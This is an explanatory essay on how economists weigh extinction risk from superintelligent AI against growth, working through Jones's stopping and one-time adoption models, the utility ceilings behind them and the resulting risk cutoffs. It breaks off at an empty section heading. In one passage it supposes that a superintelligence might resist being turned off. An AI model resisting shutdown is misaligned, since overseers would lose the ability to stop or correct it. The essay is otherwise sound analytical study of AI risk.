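# Whether to build machines that outperform humans: how economists weigh extinction risk against growth

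## The choice, and the tools economists use to weigh it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Economists who take the prospect seriously think that machines able to do research could produce new ideas faster, and so raise incomes many times over. They also think the same machines could kill everyone if their goals conflict with human ones. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In the 2020s, a few economists began to apply cost-benefit analysis to the decision to build such machines, asking how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for a given gain.

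In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2023) compared AI's possible gains with those from electricity and the internet, and its possible danger with that of nuclear weapons, and said the two probably come together. Growth depends on people finding new ideas, and people are scarce and slow to train. A program that does a researcher's job needs no schooling, and its owner can run a million copies at once, as Jones pointed out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Only a very capable system could do that job or overpower the people who made it. So a forecaster who assumes explosive growth can't also assume that the machines will be too weak to do harm.

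Some benefits of AI don't require superintelligence. Programs that predict how proteins fold have already helped biologists, and they are nowhere near superintelligent. A society could get many gains of that kind without taking the large risk of building superintelligence, but a simple yes-or-no model leaves out this option.

### Expected utility, with death at zero

The standard tool is expected utility. Economists assign each possible outcome a number for how good it would be, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results for each option. The option with the larger total is better. In these models a social planner makes the calculation. The planner is an imagined single decision-maker who maximises the summed expected welfare of everyone counted. Jones leaves aside how anyone would stop AI research if the planner decided against it.

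Economists write u(c) for flow utility, the wellbeing a person gets from one year of life at consumption level c, and they set the utility of death at zero. Zero looks like a claim about what death is like. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that it isn't one. Take a person with no heirs who survives with probability p. Alive, the person enjoys utility a(c). Dead, the person gets some constant M, whatever that may be. Expected utility is then

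p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M

Subtracting M from the value of both states turns this into p·u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. The ranking of gambles doesn't change, because the expected value of each one falls by M. u(c) measures how much better a year of life is than being dead.

In most of economics, adding a constant to utility doesn't change anyone's choices. A shopper who rates tea three points above coffee still prefers tea after both scores rise by a hundred. But when survival is at stake, the constant matters a great deal, because a person receives it only while alive.

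Economists estimate how much people value safety from what they pay for it, or from the extra wage they demand for a risky job. They use these amounts to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people pay for small reductions in risk that together would save one life on average. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, gives the example of people who would each pay $10,000 to eliminate a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A thousand of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is roughly the figure used in US policy.

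Jones turns it into a yearly amount. A 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns wellbeing into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption. Of course hardly anyone could hand over six years' consumption for one year of life. The figure describes small trades: a person would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year. Economists call the most that people would give up to remove or reduce a risk their willingness to pay.

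Economists infer a VSL from how people deal with small risks, but the gamble on superintelligence may involve a risk of 1 in 10 or more. To extrapolate to risks that large, they must assume a shape for u(c), and a good part of the answer depends on that assumption.

### Why utility needs a constant, and why the constant becomes a ceiling

An extra thousand dollars means a lot to a poor person and little to a rich one. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. "Curvature" is a shorter name for it, because a higher γ bends the graph of u(c) more sharply. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1, three quarters if γ is 2 and seven eighths if γ is 3. The utility function with this property is

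u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

with log c, the natural logarithm, in place of the fraction when γ = 1.

When γ = 2, the fraction becomes −1/c, which is negative at every income. If death counts as zero and nothing is added to the fraction, a planner would rate every life, however rich, as worse than no life, and would welcome extinction. Economists therefore add a constant, ū ("u-bar"), large enough to make life worth having. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, observed that many earlier papers on the value of life had left out this constant and so had to keep γ between zero and one.

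As consumption grows, the term −1/c rises towards zero, so u(c) rises towards ū but never reaches it. Utility has a ceiling like this for every γ above 1, and economists call this case bounded utility. When γ is exactly 1, they call it log utility. A given percentage rise in consumption then adds the same amount of wellbeing at any level of wealth, and utility can grow without limit.

We can measure consumption so that today's US average is 1, and choose ū so that u(1) = 6. (The marginal value of consumption at c = 1 is exactly 1 for any γ, so u(1) and v(1) are equal.) For γ = 2, this makes ū equal to 7, so an average American already has 86% of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could bring. For γ = 3, the share is 92%. If people value another year of life this much compared with more goods in this one, and the value of an extra dollar falls this fast, then more goods can add little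 to their wellbeing. Longer life can add more because it adds years instead of adding consumption to a year, and it changes Jones's results a great deal.

The formula gives implausible results at low incomes. With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c reaches zero at one seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3 it reaches zero at about $11,000. Below those levels, the formula implies that death is better than life. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which places people there below both levels, yet they plainly want to live. In an earlier model by Rosen, a person just above the zero point prefers life to death but would still pay to raise the risk of dying, because survivors share the wealth of the dead and the extra consumption is worth more to them than the lost safety. The calculations are more reliable for incomes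 above American levels, where AI is supposed to take people, than for a planner who counts the whole world.

### A tenfold rise in income

Suppose building a machine is a single gamble. If it goes well, everyone's consumption rises from 1 to 10 at once and stays there. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Without the machine, consumption stays at 1.

Call the probability of failure δ. Using the machine yields expected utility (1 − δ)·u(10) + δ·0, and refusing it yields u(1) = 6. The planner should accept as long as (1 − δ)·u(10) is larger than 6. The highest one-time probability of extinction at which adoption still raises expected welfare is the risk cutoff, δ*:

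δ* = 1 − 6/u(10)

With log utility, ū is 6 and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so u(10) = 8.303 and the cutoff is 1 − 6/8.303, or 27.7%. With γ = 2, u(10) = 7 − 1/10 = 6.9, and the cutoff drops to 13.0%. With γ = 3, the fraction in the utility function is −1/(2c²), so ū is 6.5, u(10) is 6.495 and the cutoff is 7.6%. Moving from log utility to γ = 3 therefore lowers the acceptable risk by almost three quarters, even though the machine, the prize and the value of life today stay the same.

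| γ | ū | u(10) | Cutoff, tenfold consumption | Cutoff, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.303 | 27.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 6.9 | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

The last column concerns a singularity, which in these models means growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite in finite time. Here it happens at once. For γ above 1, infinite consumption lifts utility to ū and no further. Since u(1) = ū − 1/(γ−1), and u(1) is also v, the ceiling ū equals v + 1/(γ−1). Put that in the place of u(10) and the cutoff simplifies to

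δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v)

which is 1/7 for γ = 2 and 1/13 for γ = 3. With log utility there is no ceiling, so the prize is infinite, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones calls that unappealing.

Going from ten times today's consumption to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by little more than one percentage point when γ is 2, and by less than a tenth of a point when γ is 3. At these values of γ, there is therefore little reason to argue about exactly how rich the machines would make us. The value of life, v, matters more. With γ at 2, halving v from 6 to 3 raises the cutoff for infinite consumption to 25%, while doubling it from 6 to 12 lowers the cutoff to 7.7%.

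A cutoff is practical because economists can compute it without knowing the real danger. Leigh raises Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for situations where no one can put probabilities on the outcomes as an insurer would. Extinction by a technology that doesn't exist yet is about as clear a case as any. People with different guesses about the danger can at least use the cutoff to see where the line between yes and no falls. Some models instead use an annual risk, the probability of catastrophe in each year that the technology is in use. An annual risk of 1% over ten years gives a total risk of a little under 10%.

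### Time, and who counts

Nothing in the example depended on how many people there are or how much the future matters. In general the planner adds up wellbeing over time,

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt)·u(c_t)·S_t dt

where E stands for the expected value and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. The discount rate ρ is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing gets less weight than present wellbeing. If consumption is constant, N people who each get u(c) a year for ever add up to N·u(c)/ρ. The same N and the same ρ then stand on both sides of the comparison, and they cancel.

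They stop cancelling if the gains arrive slowly or if incomes would have grown anyway. If the world would be rich in a century even without the machine, a patient planner has less reason to gamble for riches now. The choice of ρ can also greatly change the result over long periods. Economists often use 3 to 5% a year, and Leigh points out that at 5% Christopher Columbus alone would count for more than all 8 billion people now alive. At 1%, someone who lived 500 years ago would count for as much as about 145 people alive today.

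Economists must also decide whose wellbeing to count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist anyway count, so those who would never be born lose nothing. The total view, as the philosopher Derek Parfit called it, includes the good lives that extinction prevents as part of the loss. In the tenfold example, both views lead to the same cutoffs because every life, present or future, stands to gain and lose in the same proportion. The cutoffs differ when AI changes how long people live or how many people there will be.

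Under either view, the planner considers a 10% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of 10% of the population equally bad, since each individual faces the same odds. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the first prospect is worse, and that including this feeling in the model could lower the cutoffs.

### Where the method came from

Rosen was writing about occupational hazards and carcinogens, and valued the survival of one person at a time. In a 2004 book, Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, made the early case for applying cost-benefit analysis to extinction itself. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, describes how Posner picked out asteroid impacts, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and argued that even very rough estimates of probability and damage would be enough. Posner also discussed superintelligent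 machines, but set them aside as a threat that needed decades of further science.

The accelerator case shows the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Physicists had discussed whether colliding heavy nuclei might create a form of matter that converts everything it touches. A review of the book in The Harvard Crimson calculated that a 1 in 10 million chance, over a decade, of 6 billion people dying amounts to 60 expected deaths a year, which can be compared with the value of the physics. Posner insisted on the yearly comparison, and he applied the same rule to tsunami protection in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). But the probability is very uncertain. According to Parson, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the upper bound at 1 in 500 million a year, while a team at Brookhaven, the American laboratory with the accelerator, put it at 1 in 500,000. With 6 billion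 people at stake, those bounds correspond to at most 12 and 12,000 expected deaths a year, respectively.

Posner also valued the end of humanity at $600 trillion, according to a hostile review in Mises Daily that treats the figure as a reductio ad absurdum. That is $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive, a hundredth of the American VSL, so if anything it looks low. Parson found the case for taking each danger more seriously persuasive, but thought it rested on separate arguments for each, and that Posner had developed the common framework thinly and applied it unevenly. Posner judged the upside of technology without a formula. *Catastrophe* (Posner 2004) calls the prospect of turning people into nearly immortal "near-gods" a "dubious plus", and certainly a smaller one than extinction would be a minus. A planner with bounded utility reaches a similar view of unlimited consumption.

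In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because all later human lives depend on it. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of stopping an extinction-level asteroid. His conclusion relies on the total view. A later paper, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, uses standard cost-benefit analysis to call for much higher spending, without giving special weight to the far future.

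Economists studying AI took the utility function from research on health spending. Hall and Jones wanted to explain why the share of resources Americans spent on health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They argued that a third car adds little to the life of someone who already has two, while another year of life adds a whole year of wellbeing. As people grow richer, they should therefore shift spending from goods to survival, and Hall and Jones projected an optimal health share above 30% by the middle of this century. With the numbers used above and γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption, and each of those years of consumption is worth twice as much money. With log utility, the value rises only from 6 to 6.7 years of consumption.

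The health share could also rise for other reasons, such as expensive new treatments and insurance that hides their cost. Hall and Jones replied that the share had risen in nearly every advanced country, under very different payment systems, and that someone must have judged the new treatments worth inventing. They conceded that the share would stop rising if medicine ran out of ways to lengthen life. The rising share is even weaker evidence for choosing γ, because by their own account log utility can also produce it.

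## How long to run a dangerous source of growth: Jones's first model

The planner in the tenfold example faces a single gamble of fixed size. In the first of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones instead lets the planner choose how long to run AI before switching it off. AI makes consumption grow quickly while it runs, but each year it could also kill everyone.

Jones published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones 2024). The working paper came out in November 2023, more than two years before he took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He took leave on 30 June 2026, according to the author's note to Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a later article.

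The model has three main quantities. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and humanity faces an annual risk of extinction δ. The planner chooses T, the running time. If the AI runs for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to

c = c₀·e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity survives is

S(T) = e^(−δT)

With g at 10% and δ at 1%, ten years of running multiplies consumption by 2.7 and leaves a 90.5% chance of survival.

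Jones simplifies by making everything happen at once. The planner picks T, and then either everyone dies or everyone jumps to the new level of consumption and stays there for ever. So T measures how intensively society uses the AI. In its notes on a talk by Jones, Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, suggests thinking of T as "years of use".

### The stopping rule

If humanity survives, the total welfare of N people at a discount rate ρ is N·u(c)/ρ, as before. Expected welfare is therefore

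EU(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to a person's yearly wellbeing. It also lowers the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy u(c). Differentiating with respect to T puts the gain and the loss side by side:

dEU/dT = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · [g·c·u′(c) − δ·u(c)]

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the sign depends only on what is inside them. The planner should keep going while g·c·u′(c) is larger than δ·u(c), and stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by c·u′(c) turns u(c) into v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The stopping rule is then

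v(c) = g/δ

With g = 10% and δ = 1% again, running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by 10%, which is worth a tenth of a year's consumption in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing those years of life. At today's incomes, each year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is 0.06 of a year's consumption against a gain of 0.10, and the planner lets the AI run. But v(c) rises as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss also reaches 0.10, and the planner switches the AI off. Jones calls g/δ, here equal to 10, the AI benefit-cost ratio.

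The rule gives a stopping point only if life becomes more valuable as consumption grows, which is true when γ is 1 or more. With γ = 0.5, v would fall from 6 towards 2 as people grew richer. A planner facing a 1% annual risk would then never stop, even as the chance of survival fell towards zero. Jones focuses on γ of 1 and above.

N and ρ appear only in the factor outside the brackets, so they drop out, as they did in the tenfold example. A larger population has more lives to lose but also more people to enjoy the higher consumption. Extinction would destroy the whole future and growth would improve all of it, so patient and impatient planners stop at the same point.

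Population drops out of the rule because the AI doesn't change it. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, worked out the rule for the case where running the AI also makes the population grow at a rate n. The rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n), so population growth offsets part of the annual risk. If n is as large as δ, another year of running the AI is always worth it, however high the total risk has become. That is hard to accept unless one holds the total view and thinks new people can make up for the chance of losing the existing ones.

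### Forty years or four and a half

Jones sets v at 6 for today's incomes, rounding down from $250,000/$40,000 = 6.25. He sets g at 10% a year, which he says gives AI the benefit of the doubt, since the United States has averaged 2% for 150 years. In a model where growth depends on how fast the number of researchers increases, 10% growth would require that number to increase at least five times as fast as it does now.

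For δ he tries 1% and 2% a year, and he describes both values as "completely made up". The working paper reports these results, which are the same as in a draft from two months earlier:

| γ | Consumption multiplied by (δ = 1%) | Years of running (δ = 1%) | Total extinction risk (δ = 1%) | Years of running (δ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

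At δ = 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10, whatever γ is, but γ affects how much richer people must become first. With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4. This requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a gain of 57%. With γ = 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5, which reaches 10 after a gain of 27%.

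A 55-fold increase is about three times as large as the rise in US income per person since 1870, which Jones puts at about 18-fold. Still, a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is a very high risk to accept for it, and Jones told SIEPR that he found the result surprising. He also stressed that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

With log utility, following the rule raises expected welfare from 6 to 6.70, or about 12%. With γ = 2, welfare rises from 6 to 6.08, a gain of 1.4%, and with γ = 3 the gain is 0.7%. So once γ is 2 or more, even a planner who can choose the best possible running time gains very little from this AI, and a small drawback that the model leaves out could wipe out the gain. When γ is only just above 1, utility also has a ceiling, but it is so high that the planner gains almost as much as with log utility.

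The planner stops at 4% because another year would no longer be worth its risk. The 13% cutoff, which a planner with the same γ accepted for a tenfold rise in income, is instead the risk at which the whole gamble is no better than refusing it. With γ = 2 and δ = 1%, the planner could run the AI for about ten years, at a total risk of 9.5%, before doing worse than by never starting. Most of the benefit comes early, so it's better to stop well before then.

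### The switch at 1.7%

Doubling the risk δ from 1% to 2% cuts the log planner's running time from 40 years to zero. Starting is worthwhile only if δ·v(c₀) is less than g. With v(c₀) = 6 and g = 10%, δ must be below 10%/6, or about 1.7%, so the planner starts at a risk of 1% but not at 2%.

The limit doesn't depend on γ, because Jones chooses ū for each γ so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. Planners with different values of γ therefore face the same tradeoff at the start, and disagree only once consumption moves away from its present level. This is why every entry in the 2% column is zero.

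The results look like a sudden jump partly because Jones reports only two values of δ. Putting other values into his formula shows the running time shrinking steadily to zero:

| Annual risk δ | Years, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 26.7 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11.0 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 22% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
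| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log utility, a safer AI leads the planner to run the machine for so much longer that the total chance of extinction goes up. As the annual risk δ approaches zero, δ·T = 1 − 6δ/g approaches 1, and the total risk approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This strange result arises because log utility keeps rising with consumption even at absurd levels of wealth. After 940 years of growth at 10%, consumption would have increased by a factor with 41 digits, and nobody has evidence about what that would be worth.

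With γ = 2, the total risk rises to a peak of about 5.4% as the AI gets safer, and then falls. The peak is the same for any growth rate because the total risk depends only on the ratio of δ to g. With γ = 3, the peak is just under 3%. A planner with a γ of 2 or more who follows Jones's rule therefore never takes a large total risk for the sake of consumption, however good the machine is. This result is more trustworthy than any single entry in the tables because it holds for all values of g and δ, which nobody knows, though it still assumes that v is 6.

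The limit on δ also changes with g and v. At a 1% annual risk, AI is worth starting only if it pushes growth above 6% a year. A machine that doubled the US growth rate to 4% would not be worth starting. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption, the limit would fall to 0.8%, and the planner would refuse even the AI with a 1% risk. If it were worth three, as it might be for a poorer population, the limit would rise to 3.3%. Without the rounding of v from 6.25 to 6, a planner with log utility would stop after 37.5 years, with consumption up 43-fold.

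### If nobody knows the risk

Jones says that our uncertainty about the annual extinction risk surely covers both 1% and 2%. A planner with log utility would run the machines for 40 years if the risk is 1% and would never run them if it is 2%, so the model can't guide a planner who has no idea which figure is right.

Underestimating the risk does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a planner with log utility believes the annual risk is 1% and runs the AI for 40 years, but the true risk is 2%. The chance of survival is then 45%, and expected welfare is 25% lower than if the planner had never started. A planner who refuses an AI that really has a 1% annual risk gives up the 12% gain. With γ = 2, the loss is 3.1% and the missed gain is 1.4%. In both cases, the loss is about twice the missed gain.

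A planner can also put probabilities on the two values. If 1% and 2% are equally likely, the average annual risk is 1.5% at the start, just below the limit. The log planner then runs the AI for about seven and a half years, at a total risk of 11%, and the planner with γ = 2 runs it for about eleven months. Uncertainty brings the log planner much closer to stopping early, although the answer still depends on the odds the planner gives each value.

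### Gains that take time, and growth without AI

No real machine could deliver 40 years of growth in an instant, but the stopping rule is the same when the gains and the danger arrive year by year. Suppose the AI has already brought consumption to c. Stopping now gives each person u(c) a year for ever, worth u(c)/ρ. Running for one more year risks losing that amount with probability δ, and raises it by g·c·u′(c)/ρ. The expected loss and the gain both contain 1/ρ, so it cancels again. The planner therefore stops at v(c) = g/δ as before, although having to wait for the gains makes the whole project less valuable.

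The assumption that there is no growth without AI matters far more. In Jones's first model, consumption never rises again once the AI is off, and it never rises at all if the planner refuses to start. That makes AI the only way to become richer. Houlden let risk arrive over time and added ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI isn't running. With 10% growth under AI and a 1% annual risk, the best running time for a planner close to log utility fell from 37 years to 15. (He used γ = 1.01 in place of 1, which is why he started from 37 years and Jones from 40.)

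The equations show why. Write g₀ for the ordinary growth rate. With log utility, the stopping rule becomes

6 + log c + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

where c is again measured relative to today's consumption. The right-hand side is smaller than before, because AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10. The left-hand side is larger, because extinction would also destroy the growth that was coming anyway. And the discount rate has returned. At a rate of 4%, log c comes to 1.5 and the AI runs for 15 years. At 2% it runs for 10 years, and at 1% the planner never starts. A patient planner can wait for ordinary growth and has more to lose.

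This change has a larger effect when γ is higher. With γ = 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, the planner starts an AI with a 1% annual risk only if the discount rate is above 7%. With γ = 3, the discount rate has to be above 13%. Economists often use 3 to 5%, and at those rates the 4.5 years and 2.4 years in Jones's table both become zero. The one-in-three risk also falls to 14%, the total over 15 years of running. Of Jones's three assumptions, the lack of ordinary growth does the most to make the gamble look attractive. Houlden points out that ordinary growth makes less difference if AI growth is very fast, because people are already so rich when the AI stops.

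The planner might also wait for the machine to become safer. Jones leaves safety research out of the model, but notes that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and only then do a calculation like his. Houlden modelled a six-month pause before starting an AI that raises growth to 30% and carries a 1% annual risk, assuming the pause would cut that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was fairly low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. It increased the discounted value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4% in the bad cases. Houlden also estimated the best length for a pause, but in August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

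All these versions assume that the danger is spread evenly over the years of use and ends when the planner turns the AI off, while society keeps the wealth. These assumptions might suit a laboratory that makes a hazardous chemical, but they fit a superintelligence less well, because it might resist being turned off or might be most dangerous soon after people build it. If most of the risk comes at the beginning, a planner who stops after four years has faced nearly as much danger as one who stops after forty, so the main decision is whether to build the machine.

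## A single gamble on adoption: Jones's second model

The second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that society can't use a superintelligence for a few years and then turn it off, so the planner decides only once whether to adopt it permanently or reject it permanently. Adoption kills everyone with probability δ, but if people survive it, the AI never threatens them again. This makes δ a one-time probability, whereas in the stopping model it was annual. Jones computes a cutoff, δ*, which readers can compare with their own estimates of the risk, since he doesn't estimate δ himself.

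He also drops the assumption that incomes grow only with AI, which did the most to make AI look attractive in the stopping model. Incomes now grow at 2% a year even if society refuses the AI. The new model includes births and deaths, so he can ask what happens if the AI also makes people live longer.

### What goes into the welfare total

The planner again adds up discounted wellbeing, this time for a population that can grow or shrink:

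U = ∫ e^(−ρt)·N_t·u(c_t) dt

The population N_t starts at N₀ and grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m. Consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g. These rates stay constant for ever, so the integral has a short solution. For γ above 1 it is

U(g, m) = N₀·[ ū/R − (1/(γ−1)) · 1/(R + (γ−1)g) ], where R = ρ − b + m

R is the rate at which the future loses weight in the total. Impatience (ρ) and deaths (m) raise it, and births (b) lower it. If R is 2%, one unit of wellbeing a year for each person adds up to 1/R, or 50 units, over the whole future. The term ū/R is therefore what the future would be worth if everybody lived at the utility ceiling from today on. The term after the minus sign is the wellbeing people miss because they are not yet infinitely rich. Growth reduces this shortfall.

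The cutoff has the same form as in the tenfold example, with these totals in place of a single year's utility:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

N₀ appears in both totals, so it cancels. Jones keeps the value of a year of life at 6, sets ρ − b at 1%, and assumes a mortality rate of 1% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, so R is 2%. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year or, in a singularity, becomes infinite immediately.

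For γ = 2 the whole calculation fits on a few lines. The ceiling ū is 7, so the term ū/R comes to 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and welfare is 325. With 10% growth the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, and welfare is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The working paper gives these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
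|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility, because the solution above works only when γ is greater than 1. Utility then has a ceiling of 106, compared with 6 for an average American today, so the planner would accept a 93% chance of extinction for a singularity. With exact log utility, the cutoff is 36% for 10% growth and again 100% for a singularity.

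Jones says the 35% confirms the one-in-three result of the stopping model. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the earlier one is the risk at the best stopping point and the 35% is a break-even risk. In both models, the acceptable risk falls steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2. At γ = 1.5, the formula gives a break-even risk of 10.3% for fast growth and 16.7% for a singularity.

### Why infinite income is worth so little

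With γ = 2, a planner offered infinite consumption for everyone, starting today, should refuse if the chance of extinction is above 7.1%. When mortality doesn't change, the singularity cutoff simplifies to

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) · 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/R)

where g₀ is ordinary growth without AI. Putting in γ = 2, v = 6, g₀ = 2% and R = 2% gives

δ* = 1/7 · 1/2 = 1/14 = 7.1%

The 1/7 is how far an average American is below the ceiling now, the same 14.3% as in the tenfold example.

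The 1/2 appears because ordinary growth would close much of that gap anyway. The gap shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer, and the planner's weight on the future also shrinks by 2% a year. Added up over all time, the gap comes to 25, compared with 50 if incomes stayed constant. The singularity would eliminate those 25 units out of a possible 350, and 25/350 is again 1/14.

With γ = 3, people start closer to the ceiling, only 1/13 away, and the gap closes by 4% a year. The cutoff is 1/13 · 1/3, or 2.6%.

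Growth of 10% a year reduces the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, which is two thirds of the gain from infinite income. Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% would be "just as good as a singularity". At γ = 2 that is a slight overstatement, but the acceptable risk differs by only about two percentage points between the two cases. Growiec and Prettner (2025) agree in *The Economics of p(doom)* that abundance can outweigh extinction only if utility has no ceiling.

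The ceiling is itself uncertain, because economists set ū from what Americans pay for safety today, when money buys only today's goods. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines or electronics, so the ceiling may rise as people invent new things. If AI brought products that raised ū from 7 to 8, the singularity would be worth 400 instead of 350, and the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 18.8%. That modest rise in the ceiling would add more value than unlimited quantities of existing goods, but nobody has measured whether new inventions raise it.

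### What changes when people live longer

An AI that can speed up research enough to raise growth to 10% could probably also find treatments for cancer and heart disease. Jones assumes it halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The highest extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

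The utility ceiling limits wellbeing within each year but not the number of years, so longer lives still add utility. Hall and Jones explained the growth of health spending in the same way. In the formula, lower mortality reduces R from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted years of life per person alive today from 50 to 66.7. If everybody already lived at the ceiling, the cutoff would be 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. The cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are slightly higher because they also include the gain from higher income.

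Jones writes that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". In a model with an annual extinction risk δ and an ordinary mortality rate m, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters. Suppose an AI brings a 0.5% annual risk of killing everyone but lowers ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5%. Each person still faces a 1% chance of dying every year. The higher income is therefore a net gain, as long as the planner gives no extra weight to everyone dying together.

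Almost all of the rise in the cutoff comes from longer lives. If the AI halved mortality and did nothing for growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 25.8%. Halving mortality also makes the cutoff much less sensitive to the value of life, v. With fast growth alone, the cutoff rises to 8.7% when v is 3 instead of 6, and drops to 2.6% when v is 12. When mortality is also halved, the same changes in v move the cutoff only between 32% and 27%.

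The cutoff is more sensitive to timing. Jones assumes that mortality falls on the day of adoption, but new treatments take years to develop and test. If people had to wait 20 years for the halving of mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 22.6%, and with a 50-year wait it would be 15.5%. He also assumes that without AI mortality stays at 1% forever, although incomes keep growing. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years anyway, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 20%. These are still large risks, several times what the planner would accept for higher income.

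### Caring more about the future

Patient and impatient planners disagree in this model, though they agreed in the stopping model and the tenfold example. Greater patience can make a planner either more or less willing to adopt.

Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. With mortality at 1%, this makes R 0.55%, so the planner gives far more weight to distant years. The singularity cutoffs become:

| γ | Income only, baseline | Income only, low discounting | Mortality halved, baseline | Mortality halved, low discounting |
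|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

When only income rises, patience makes the planner more careful, as in the stopping model with ordinary growth. In the formula for γ = 2, the factor of 1/2 falls to 0.22. As R approaches zero, so does the cutoff, and the planner would accept no risk of extinction even for infinite consumption.

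When the AI also halves mortality, R drops from 0.55% to 0.05%. The future is then worth 2,000 discounted years per person, 11 times the 182 without the AI, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The cutoff is nearly the same for any γ above about 1.5, because higher consumption barely affects the result. If the AI reduced R to zero, welfare would be infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

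Extending a person's life from 100 to 200 years accounts for only part of the 11-fold increase in life. The rest comes from population growth.

### Whose extra years are they?

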